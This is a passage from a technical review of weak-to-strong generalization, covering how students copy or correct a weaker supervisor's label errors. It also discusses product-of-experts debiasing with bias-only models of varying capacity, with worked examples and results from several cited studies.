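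Part of the decline may be unrelated to copying. A small student is similar to its supervisor, so it would get many of the same questions wrong even if it had trained on correct labels. A larger student makes fewer of these mistakes, so its error imitation rate would be lower even if wrong labels influenced it just as much. Comparing each student with an identical one trained on correct labels would separate copied errors from those the student would have made anyway.

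When the error imitation rate falls, copied errors can also become a larger share of the student's remaining errors. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30 of 100 items. A small student repeats 20 of those errors and adds 10 of its own, while a large student repeats 12 and adds 1. The error imitation rate falls from 67% to 40%, but the copied share of the student's errors rises from 20 of 30 to 12 of 13. There would be fewer copied errors for debiasing to remove in the large student, but almost any further gain in accuracy would have to come from removing them.

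Two other experiments by Burns and colleagues support the premise that strong students already know much of what they need. In one, the researchers tested models on seven of the language tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Most models did poorly, but the largest were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models already fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The students' own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%, so their activations held enough information to correct some of their errors, although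 extracting it required correct labels.

### Why a mistake can be costly to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the student knowing the answer in advance. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels nine close paraphrases of it. A student that gives all ten the same answer can match the wrong label only by contradicting the nine correct ones, so it fits the labels best by getting the mislabelled review right.

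The formal version needs a definition of "close". Each input $x$ has a neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x)$, such as its fluent paraphrases, and a student is robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and its neighbours the same label. Now consider the inputs that share one true label. The supervisor mislabels a fraction $\alpha$ of them, with $\alpha$ below one half. Call the correctly labelled inputs good and the mislabelled ones bad. The data satisfy expansion with constant $c$ if, for every sufficiently large set $U$ of good inputs on which some student could be right and robust,

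$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c\,P(U \mid \text{good}).$$

If $c$ is 0.85 and a robust student is right on 90% of the good inputs, the neighbours of those inputs include at least 76% of the bad ones. Robustness forces the student to give these the same answer, which is the true one. For a student that is robust everywhere, and under some further conditions on $c$ and on how well it fits the labels, the theorem by Lang and colleagues reduces to

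$$\text{true error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right),$$

where $d$ is the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor. This guarantees that the student beats the supervisor's error rate $\alpha$ whenever $d$ is below $\tfrac32 c\,\alpha$. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. They estimated $c$ by generating paraphrases of the reviews. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five runs.

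| True label | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Estimated $c$ | Bound on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The theory separates the two cases by whether the student's disagreement is below the threshold $\tfrac32 c\,\alpha$. The disagreement is below the threshold on negative reviews (0.12 against 0.14) but above it on positive ones (0.29 against 0.25). (The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem.) These results come from a single dataset with a very crude supervisor, and Lang and colleagues describe their search for the worst-case $c$ as a heuristic.

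The theory gives less support than it may seem to the claim that stronger students copy fewer supervisor errors. The constant $c$ is a worst case over all the functions the student could learn. If the neighbourhoods stay the same, giving the student more functions to choose from can lower $c$ but never raise it. Greater capability therefore helps only if the student also gets better at recognising which inputs belong together.

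Lang and colleagues make a related point with a student whose only input is which words a review contains. It can rely entirely on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes. The SentenceBERT student avoided this partly because a linear classifier on fixed vectors could not fit the rule exactly. A large language model with all its weights fine-tuned does not have this restriction and could presumably learn to detect the two words.

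The argument also holds only if mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours. A supervisor with a misconception will probably approve every paraphrase of a false answer based on it. The student can then copy the mistake without contradicting any correct labels nearby. *Trust Functions* (2026), which filters out labels that are likely to be wrong, cites the same theory for the view that errors pass to the student unless the geometry of the data lets the student correct them.

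Another group of theories ties the student's gain to its "misfit", the discrepancy between its predictions and the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes the result, which it credits to Charikar and colleagues, as

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a residual term. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit and gains nothing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why the gain usually requires a larger student. More capacity makes the truth easier to represent, but it also makes the supervisor's labels easier to fit.

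### How more labels can erase the gain

Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would produce perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. They saw students move toward imitation within a single pass through the data. Accuracy typically rose throughout training when the gap between student and supervisor was small, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs rather than memorizing individual labels.

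To estimate the damage, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find the best point to stop training. Stopping there instead of at the end raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. On the language tasks, stopping there was 10 points better than stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked. A developer without correct labels could not have found the best stopping point.

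This overfitting is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because a larger student can lose more during training and still copy fewer errors at the end. In the example with two students, both moved 60% of the distance towards the supervisor's mistake, which was 2.3 in log-odds for the stronger student and 1.1 for the weaker one. The stronger student moved further but still ended up favouring the correct answer. How long larger students keep this advantage depends on the number of labels.

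Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, followed the process much further. They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch to reproduce a teacher's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word), using 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of text. Students larger than their teacher could outperform it when data was limited, but with enough tokens their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger student can represent the function its teacher computes, and will settle on it given enough of the teacher's outputs. They add that this doesn't explain why the student outperforms the teacher before then.

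These students had no pretraining, so they had no earlier knowledge for the teacher's errors to override. They also saw the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than a single label. A pretrained student that learns from a few thousand labels might be far from the point where the gain disappears. But the explanation also applies to a pretrained student with unlimited labels.

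The effect should also disappear when the gap in capability is large enough, even if the number of labels stays fixed. A student only somewhat larger than its supervisor may have no easy way to represent the supervisor's quirks, but a far more capable one could learn an accurate model of the supervisor. Predicting what the supervisor would say always fits the labels better than predicting the truth. Burns and colleagues found no such turning point for error imitation on the language tasks, although their models covered a wide range of sizes.

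*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear regression in which the teacher learns from noisy data and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions. The two models have the same capacity, and both train to convergence without regularization (any penalty or restriction that keeps a model simple). The student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it misses the signal, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. The range depends on the noise and the structure of the inputs, and in some cases it splits into two separate intervals.

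Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher and find that whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When labels are scarcer, the student beats the teacher only within a bounded range of label counts, so adding labels eventually removes the gain despite the student's greater capacity. When features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to beat the teacher, and extra labels help. The effect of capacity in this model therefore depends on how many labels the student gets.

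*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to strong students. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which limits how closely a student can fit its labels. Wu and colleagues prove that the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data increase, even when the teacher's error does not shrink. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, more labels and more features generally help in this setting once the penalty is well tuned. The penalty does the filtering that scarce labels do in their own model. In practice, tuning it would probably require some correct labels, as choosing when to stop training does.

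Both analyses concern regression, and Zeinalpour and Najafi study error that comes largely from noise in the teacher's training data. A misconception that appears consistently across many inputs could be harder to filter out.

### Tasks where larger students recovered less

Burns and colleagues found that PGR on the language tasks rose as students got larger. On chess puzzles, where the student had to predict the best first move, PGR fell as students got larger for any given supervisor, and it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modelling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size.

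A falling PGR doesn't by itself show that larger students copy more errors. If the supervisor's accuracy is 40% and a small and a large student both reach 50%, PGR is 0.5 for the small student with a ceiling of 60% and 0.25 for the large one with a ceiling of 80%, even though they make the same number of errors. In chess, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy flatten and possibly decline as students grew. In reward modelling, agreement with the supervisor's errors fell with student size, so a low PGR and a declining error imitation rate can occur together.

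According to the argument from pretraining, these results may be poor because the true concept is less prominent in what the student has learned. Burns and colleagues tested this for reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even relative to a ceiling model with the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought PGR to 30–40%.

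To narrow the gap between supervisor and student in chess, Burns and colleagues had the weakest model label data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Students may copy the errors of human supervisors more readily than those of small models. The students in these experiments had not been trained to predict small models' answers, so their supervisors' mistakes may have been unfamiliar, but they had been trained on a great deal of human writing. A future model could be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that it might reproduce human judgments. They suggest that their results may therefore overstate how well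 students generalize.

Familiarity with the tasks could also have inflated the results. Pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the test sets, whereas people may one day supervise models on tasks that no one has written about. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student did significantly better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can improve on its supervisor without seeing labelled examples in pretraining, but the student was presumably no more familiar with AlexNet's mistakes than it would be with a small language model's.

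### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments confirm that students can outperform weaker supervisors, but their results on the effect of student size are less consistent. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion, and found consistent gains across 21 language datasets. Because the experiment used only one pair of models, it can't show how the gain changes with student size. Wen and colleagues also used one pair, on datasets chosen so that they couldn't be solved just by remembering pretraining data.

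One method their AI agents found shows how much can depend on the student's prior knowledge. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any fine-tuning. The method carried over from chat preferences to checking mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) comes closest to repeating the agreement measurement. As students grew, their agreement with the supervisor fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with the confidence loss and from 0.89 to 0.79 with generative fine-tuning. The paper's text reports a decline for every method, but a figure caption describes the plain fine-tuning baseline as stable. The confidence loss is meant to make students disagree with weak labels, so a decline under that loss is weak evidence of what they do without it. The agreement figures also combine items the supervisor got right with items it got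 wrong.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports two trends for its own alignment method. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Larger students also appeared to gain more, but the paper's example compares a 3-billion supervisor and 7-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor and 3-billion student. The first pair has both a larger student and a larger supervisor, so the supervisor could account for the greater gain.

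Differences between the student's and supervisor's mistakes may matter more than model size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would predict. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more on tasks where this overlap with their supervisor was smaller. This fits the idea that a student corrects supervisor errors it would not have made itself.

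Goel and colleagues also found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If developers replace weak supervisors with capable ones, a student may share many of its supervisor's errors before training begins. The finding does not imply that a student becomes more like a small supervisor when only the student grows.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) did keep the supervisor fixed while the student grew, but in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Each student learned from 50 billion tokens of real text and a teacher's predictions for that text. The table shows how a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher changed each student's results compared with training on the text alone. Positive numbers are improvements. The first two columns use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

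| Student's parameters | Perplexity on text like the training data | Perplexity on other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8 billion | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

As students got larger, the weak teacher did more harm on familiar text, and its benefit on the benchmarks shrank and then disappeared. Results on other kinds of text improved at every size, with no clear trend. The harm on familiar text grew because a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher falls further short of what larger students could learn from the text itself. The students also trained on the real text, which kept correcting them in a way that labels from a weak supervisor alone would not. The greater harm on familiar text doesn't necessarily mean that larger students copied a larger share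 of the teacher's errors.

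## The argument for a more capable bias-only model, and what happens when it is too capable

If students learn the errors that a bias-only model misses, one response is to build a bias-only model that misses fewer. A small neural network that reads the whole essay could predict many kinds of mistake that a word count can't, including some that nobody has noticed. Debiasing could then protect stronger students as well as it protects weaker ones, as long as the bias-only model improves along with them. The risk is that a more capable bias-only model also predicts more of the supervisor's correct labels, and product-of-experts (PoE) training removes whatever the bias-only model predicts, whether or not it is correct.

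### A small model that finds the shortcut itself

A hand-built bias-only model usually covers one known bias. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* needed two for the task of judging sentence pairs: one that read only the hypothesis, and another built from syntactic heuristics and similarity features for the HANS test set. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, tried to do without this step. They assumed that most dataset biases are simpler than the patterns that solve the task. A smaller network that trains alongside the student should then pick up the biases, and leave the rest to the student. Their method works as follows:

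1. Pair the student with a model that has at most half as many parameters.
2. Combine the two models' predictions as in the 2019 method, but also add the log of each label's overall frequency.
3. To the loss of the combined prediction, add the smaller model's own loss on the same label, multiplied by 0.2.
4. Update both models together, and discard the smaller one at test time.

If $\hat y^{e}$ is the combined prediction and $\hat y^{l}$ the smaller model's, the loss on an example with label $y$ is

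$$L(\hat y^{e}, y) + 0.2\,L(\hat y^{l}, y).$$

The label frequencies in step 2 are the factor $p(c)$ that the same researchers had dropped in 2019. The larger change is that the bias-only model is no longer trained and frozen beforehand. Both models can learn a simple pattern, but the extra loss favors learning it in the smaller one.

The extra loss is a weak incentive, so Clark and colleagues also required the features that the two models extract to be independent given the label. As in the 2019 derivation, if the features are independent in this sense, the right way to combine the two models' predictions is to multiply them and divide by the label's overall frequency. To impose the constraint, they fit a small classifier to each model's features separately, so that each classifier predicted the label as well as it could alone, and then combined the two predictions this way. If both sets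 of features contain the same information, the combination counts it twice and becomes overconfident, which raises the loss.

Length in the three-cue example shows the effect. The supervisor approves 75% of long answers and 25% of short ones. Leaving the other cues aside, the average losses are:

| Model that uses length | Loss of the combined prediction | Total, with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
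| The smaller model only | 0.562 | 0.675 |
| The student only | 0.562 | 0.701 |
| Both | 0.655 | 0.767 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0.832 |

The total is lowest when the smaller model alone uses length. The constraint prevents the two models from sharing the cue, with each supplying half of the log-odds. If they did share it, the combined prediction would still be exact and the total would be only 0.006 higher, so training would do little to remove the rest of the bias from the student.

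The 2019 method assumed that the bias and the other features were independent given the label, whereas this one tries to make the models' features independent given the label. That could cause trouble in essay grading, where, among essays with the same mark, the longer ones tend to be weaker. A student that measured quality accurately would then violate the constraint whenever the smaller model used length.

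### How much of the hand-built models' gain it recovers

Clark and colleagues tested the method on data with known shortcuts. In VQA-CP, a model answers questions about images, and the most common answer to each type of question differs between the training and test data. For "What color is...?", for example, it is "white" in training and "black" in test. MNLI-Hard contains the MNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. For the animal photographs, which come from ImageNet, they trained classifiers that each see one small patch of the image. They selected photographs in which the classifiers identified the animal correctly from fewer than 5%, 10% or 20% of the patches. These photographs often have misleading backgrounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

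| Test set | No debiasing | Mixed capacity | Hand-built bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| VQA-CP, data like the training data | 77.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| MNLI-Hard | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| MNLI, ordinary test data | 84.3 | 83.3 | 76.9 |
| Animals, under 5% of patches right | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 |
| Animals, under 10% | 80.5 | 81.7 | 87.5 |
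| Animals, under 20% | 83.2 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Animals, all photographs | 90.7 | 90.1 | 78.4 |

Mixed capacity ensembling achieved 85% of the hand-built model's gain on VQA-CP, 47% on MNLI-Hard and 17% on the hardest animal photographs. The last two comparisons favour the hand-built models because the developer knew exactly what bias the test set contained. The classifier that selected the MNLI-Hard pairs also served as the bias-only model there, and the hand-built model for animals averaged the predictions of the same patches used to select the photographs. The hand-built models also reduced accuracy on ordinary data by 7.4 points on MNLI and 12.3 on the animals, while mixed capacity ensembling reduced it by about one point or less.

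Giving a bias-only model the bias directly did not always work better than mixed capacity ensembling. Clark and colleagues coloured one patch of each image of a handwritten digit so that the colour matched the digit 90% of the time. Mixed capacity ensembling raised accuracy on images with random colours from 58.5% to 74.3%, while a bias-only model that received the colour directly raised it to 73.0%.

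The independence constraint mattered most on VQA-CP, where accuracy without it was 59.1%. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on MNLI-Hard and raised it by a point on the hardest animal photographs. Reducing the weight of the extra loss to 0.1 raised accuracy on VQA-CP without the constraint to 65.4%, so the constraint helped there partly by making the choice of weight less critical.

The VQA-CP result also depended on restoring some legitimate knowledge that the smaller model had absorbed. For example, the words "how many" indicate that the answer should be a number, a pattern simple enough for the smaller model to learn. Clark and colleagues therefore used the smaller model again at test time to rule out answers it rated extremely unlikely. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1%.

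### Two biases and a model built for one of them

The hand-built model for MNLI takes only the hypothesis as input. It can detect that "not" suggests a contradiction, but it can't detect that the premise and hypothesis share most of their words, which is the shortcut HANS tests for. The student trained with this model gained 4.2 points on MNLI-Hard and 1.2 on HANS.

This result tests coverage more directly than the others, because the student, the training data and the bias-only model are the same in both figures. It fits the argument that PoE training leaves in the student whatever the bias-only model can't predict. Even the 1.2 points may be partly chance, because when Sanh and colleagues debiased the same type of student, accuracy on each half of HANS varied between runs with a standard deviation of six to eight points. Still, unlike the UrbanCars networks, the student did not get worse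 on the shortcut that the bias-only model missed.

Mixed capacity ensembling gained 2.0 points on MNLI-Hard and 3.4 on HANS, and Clark and colleagues did not tune it on HANS. In 2019, a hand-built model aimed at HANS had reached 67.9%, a gain of 6.9 points. The general-purpose model achieved about half of the specialist's gain on each bias without using a description of either one.

To see what such a model learns, Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model with about four million parameters on MNLI, then sorted by hand 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. Both patterns were shortcuts that had already been published, and the small model had learned them on its own. The other 14% fitted neither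 pattern, and they noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to prompt the model to predict a contradiction. A developer working from a list of known biases could have missed this shortcut.

Even when this small model found a shortcut, removing it did not always improve accuracy. With the small model as the bias-only model, the accuracy of a BERT student with 110 million parameters rose from 62.4% to 68.8% on HANS but fell from 77.0% to 76.5% on MNLI-Hard. On a fact-checking test without the usual clues in the claim, it rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but a similar student had reached 66.3% with a hand-built bias-only model that reads only the claim.

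### Failures at higher capacity

The smaller models in mixed capacity ensembles were fairly strong. The one for animals scored about 81% when trained alone. Clark and colleagues wanted them strong, so that they could capture a wide range of biases, but several variations on the design failed:

- They trained the smaller model by itself, froze it and used it as the bias-only model, as in the 2019 method. The student always did poorly, sometimes close to random guessing.
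- They gave both models the same capacity. The result was consistently poor and often worse than no debiasing. The model in the smaller one's place often did as well as the student on ordinary data, or better.
- For MNLI, they built the smaller model on the third or sixth layer of BERT instead of using a separate bag-of-words network. They could not get an improvement with either layer.
- For the animals, they let the smaller model branch off the student after different blocks of layers. Branching after the first block helped, after the second it helped slightly less, and after the third it did harm.

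Sanh and colleagues varied the bias-only model's size more systematically. They kept the 110-million-parameter student and used frozen BERT models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters as the bias-only model. At first, larger bias-only models improved the student's accuracy on HANS pairs where shared words mislead, with only a slight loss on MNLI. These results support the case for a more capable bias-only model, but the student trained with the largest one performed very differently, as the percentages in the table show.

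| Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS, shared words mislead | HANS, shared words point to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 26.7 | 98.1 |
| 4.4 million parameters | 81.4 | 56.4 | 81.1 |
| 41.4 million parameters | 28 | 97 | 3 |

The two HANS scores in the last row average 50%, which is what a model gets if it answers "not entailment" to nearly every pair. The student seems to have learned the shortcut in reverse, so its score of 97% is not evidence that it overcame the shortcut. On MNLI, it scored below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing. The bias-only model that caused this had well under half as many parameters as the student.

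Sanh and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in which examples dominate the student's gradient. As the bias-only model improves, it becomes confident and correct on more training examples, and these stop contributing to the gradient. Most of the gradient then comes from the few examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, which are mainly exceptions to the shortcut. The bias-only model was also fine-tuned on the same examples that the student later learned from. If the larger bias-only model had partly memorized them, it would have been confident and correct on more of them than its accuracy on new data suggests.

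An experiment with images isolates the effect of capacity more cleanly. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained networks to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images, a short coloured line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise. They then weighted each image by the probability that a bias-only network gave to the wrong class. Like PoE, this reweighting reduces the influence of whatever the bias-only network predicts well.

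Weights from a one-layer bias-only network could be used to tell whether an image contained the coloured line with 91.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when the bias-only network had the same architecture as the student, which is no better than labelling every image as free of the shortcut. The larger network had also learned to classify images without the shortcut, so its weights no longer separated the two groups. Students trained with those weights did better than undebiased students on images where the shortcut was misleading, but worse on images with no shortcut. They did worse than students trained with the small network's weights on every kind of test image.

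The small network's benefit also varied with the task. It was largest for pairs of classes that were hard to tell apart and smaller for easy pairs such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that on easy pairs even one layer can learn some of the real difference between the classes. A bias-only model of a given size can therefore be too capable for one task and suitable for another.

### Why correct knowledge disappears with the errors

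The division at the PoE optimum applies equally to cues that mislead the supervisor and cues that inform it. In the three-cue example, the evidence (a ratio of 4) tracks the truth, while length (3) and the misconception (9) mislead. The table shows what remains after the division for a student that can recognize all three cues, depending on which of them the bias-only model predicts. The last column is the student's probability of approving a long, false answer that fits the misconception.

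| Cues the bias-only model predicts | Ratios left for the student | Student's accuracy | Approval of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3 and 9 | 84.5% | 0.87 |
| Length | 4 and 9 | 74% | 0.69 |
| Length and misconception | 4 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Length and evidence | 9 | 74% | 0.90 |
| All three | None | 50% (guessing) | 0.50 |

Making the bias-only model more capable helps the student only while the next thing the bias-only model learns is an error. Suppose the bias-only model starts with length. If it learns the misconception next and the evidence last, the student's accuracy rises from 74% to 100% and then falls to 50%, so the ideal capacity is enough to learn the misconception but not the evidence. If it learns the evidence before the misconception, the student's accuracy stays at 74% and then falls to 50%, so more capability never helps.

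If the bias-only model predicts the supervisor perfectly, the student has nothing left to learn. When the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same input, a perfect bias-only model is certain of every label, so the gradient is close to zero and a pretrained student stays as it was. When the supervisor's labels vary, a perfect bias-only model predicts the probability of each label, and the loss is lowest when the student gives even odds on everything. A student that began with log-odds of −3 for a false answer, and so was fairly sure it was false, would move towards 0. PoE training would then erase knowledge that the student had before it saw any labels.

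When the supervisor is a model, such a predictor is easy to obtain, because the supervisor itself can be used. A bias-only model of the same size and type can represent every mistake the supervisor makes, including subtle ones, but it can also represent every correct judgment, since the same network produces both. Making the bias-only model smaller separates the mistakes from the correct judgments only if the mistakes are easier to learn.

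Even a weak bias-only model discounts some examples that the student would have handled properly. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared BERT with two bias-only models, one that read only part of the input and a four-million-parameter BERT. On items that both BERT and the bias-only model got right, they deleted each word in turn to measure how much each model relied on it. The two models relied on clearly different words in about a third of these items for three of the four combinations of dataset and bias-only model, and in close to half for the fourth. For one pair of sentences, the bias-only model predicted a contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT also used the matching word "worked" in the premise. Debiasing would reduce the influence of such an item even though the student was not using the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar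 point out, however, that the student might have been using a different shortcut.

One remedy is to add the student's ordinary loss to the PoE loss, which Sanh and colleagues did with a weight of 0.3. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, PoE alone had lowered the student's score from 88.7 to 83.1, and adding the ordinary loss raised it to 86.5. On passages with a distracting sentence added, the combined loss scored 56.8, better than either PoE (54.9) or ordinary training (54.0). They suspect that their small model had learned something useful about this task and that removing all of it went too far.

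The labels in SQuAD are largely correct, so the ordinary loss mostly restores valid knowledge. With a weak supervisor's labels, it would also restore some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor approves 75% of long answers only because they are long, a student trained with PoE and an accurate length model approves 50% of them, and a student trained with the ordinary loss approves 75%. A student trained on the mixture of the two losses would approve about 58%, which keeps a little over a quarter of the bias in log-odds.

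### Attempts to choose the right capacity

Later work has mostly handled the problem by restricting the bias-only model and adjusting the restriction by trial and error. The restriction can be on the model's input or training data instead of its size. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gave the bias-only model the student's own architecture but hid the premise from it. A method concurrent with Sanh and colleagues' also used a full-sized BERT but trained it on only 2,000 examples. In Sanh and colleagues' comparison, the two methods produced similar students, which scored 55.2% with the full-sized BERT and 56.4% with the four-million-parameter model on the HANS pairs where shared words mislead. *DBR* (2025) combines several restrictions by training a simple network for a single pass over 1,000 to 3,000 examples, with an input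 chosen to favour shortcuts.

*Echoes* (2023) aims for a biased model that learns the bias fully without fitting the training examples that contradict it. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the biased model's training discounts some examples. Near 0, the biased model ignores too many examples and learns too little, and the final model does badly both on average and on its worst group. Near 1, the training resembles ordinary training, and the final model does badly on its worst group. The paper uses 0.5.

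Such a setting may not carry over to another bias. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) applied two debiasing methods to seven shortcuts in question answering, such as expecting the answer close to words from the question. The researchers had to rescale the bias-only model's scores to keep it from interfering with the student's training, and the best scale was different for each shortcut. On data from other sources, both methods worked best for the shortcut that the researchers had used for tuning. One method has a setting that controls how much influence the bias-only model keeps. It worked best at 0.4, although the method's inventors had reported 2.0 with a different bias-only model.

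Researchers also disagree about which of two models should be the biased one. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) trains a deep and a shallow network together as a product of experts, with no extra loss on either. On coloured digits where 99% of the training images had the expected colour, the deeper network learned the colour and the shallower one learned the digit. The deeper network scored 99.9% when colour matched the digit and 1.9% when it didn't, against 88.3% and 83.2% for the shallower one. On a set of corrupted photographs, the deeper network learned the bias whether it had more parameters than the shallower one, fewer, or about the same number. When the two networks were equally deep, which network learned which feature changed from run to run.

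This seems to contradict mixed capacity ensembling, in which the lower-capacity model learns the bias. Clark and colleagues also used coloured digits, and their smaller model had fewer layers than the student. The most likely explanation for the different results is their extra loss, which rewards the smaller model for learning whatever it can. DeNetDM has no such term, and the outcome depends on which network can learn the colour more easily relative to the digit. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a bias-only model will learn, and the training objective and network depth can matter more.

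Most of these choices relied on correct labels. Clark and colleagues selected the weight of 0.2 using development data from the same distribution as their debiasing tests, although they used the same value for every task. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned on a small unbiased set annotated for the bias. Dagaev and colleagues, who used neither kind of data, write that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable low-capacity network and that the choice depends on one's beliefs about the problem.

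A developer with only a weak supervisor's labels would find it hard to tell whether the bias-only model was too capable, because removing valid knowledge lowers the student's agreement with held-out labels just as removing an error does. A collapse as severe as the one on MNLI would be obvious, but a moderate loss of valid knowledge would look like success. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the data probably contain a shortcut if a very simple network predicts the labels almost as well as a large one. This check needs no correct labels. On coloured digits, the simple network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%. With a weak supervisor, similar scores could also mean that the supervisor follows simple rules, some of them sound.

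### Whether complex errors stay harmless

Mixed capacity ensembling can't remove a bias that is too complex for the smaller model. Clark and colleagues accept this and write that they "expect complex dataset biases to be less problematic", because models are less prone to fit them. If they are right, only simple errors matter, and the bias-only model never needs enough capacity to learn the truth along with the errors.

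Whether a pattern is complex depends on the model learning it. Clark and colleagues used students such as BERT and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. A bias too complex for those students to learn could be easy for a much larger model. Enlarging the bias-only model to catch such biases would also let it learn more of the truth.

The premise could still hold if larger students were able to fit complex errors but doing so barely reduced their loss. That is plausible when the labels are correct, because a student that has learned the task already predicts nearly all of them. With weak supervision, some labels are wrong, so a student that has learned the task can still lower its loss by learning the supervisor's errors. The premise therefore has less support for weak supervision than for the datasets that inspired it, although training may stop before a pretrained student learns those errors.

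Evidence on how capacity affects reliance on biases is mixed. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) measured how much image classifiers exaggerate a link between class and group in their training data. The exaggeration was smallest at intermediate capacity and increased as models got smaller or larger. The paper's explanation is that small models must rely on whatever is easy to extract, while large models have room for features of both the class and the group, and can use the group to become more confident. The explanation for large models is close to the worry that stronger students will learn supervisor errors that a bias-only model misses.

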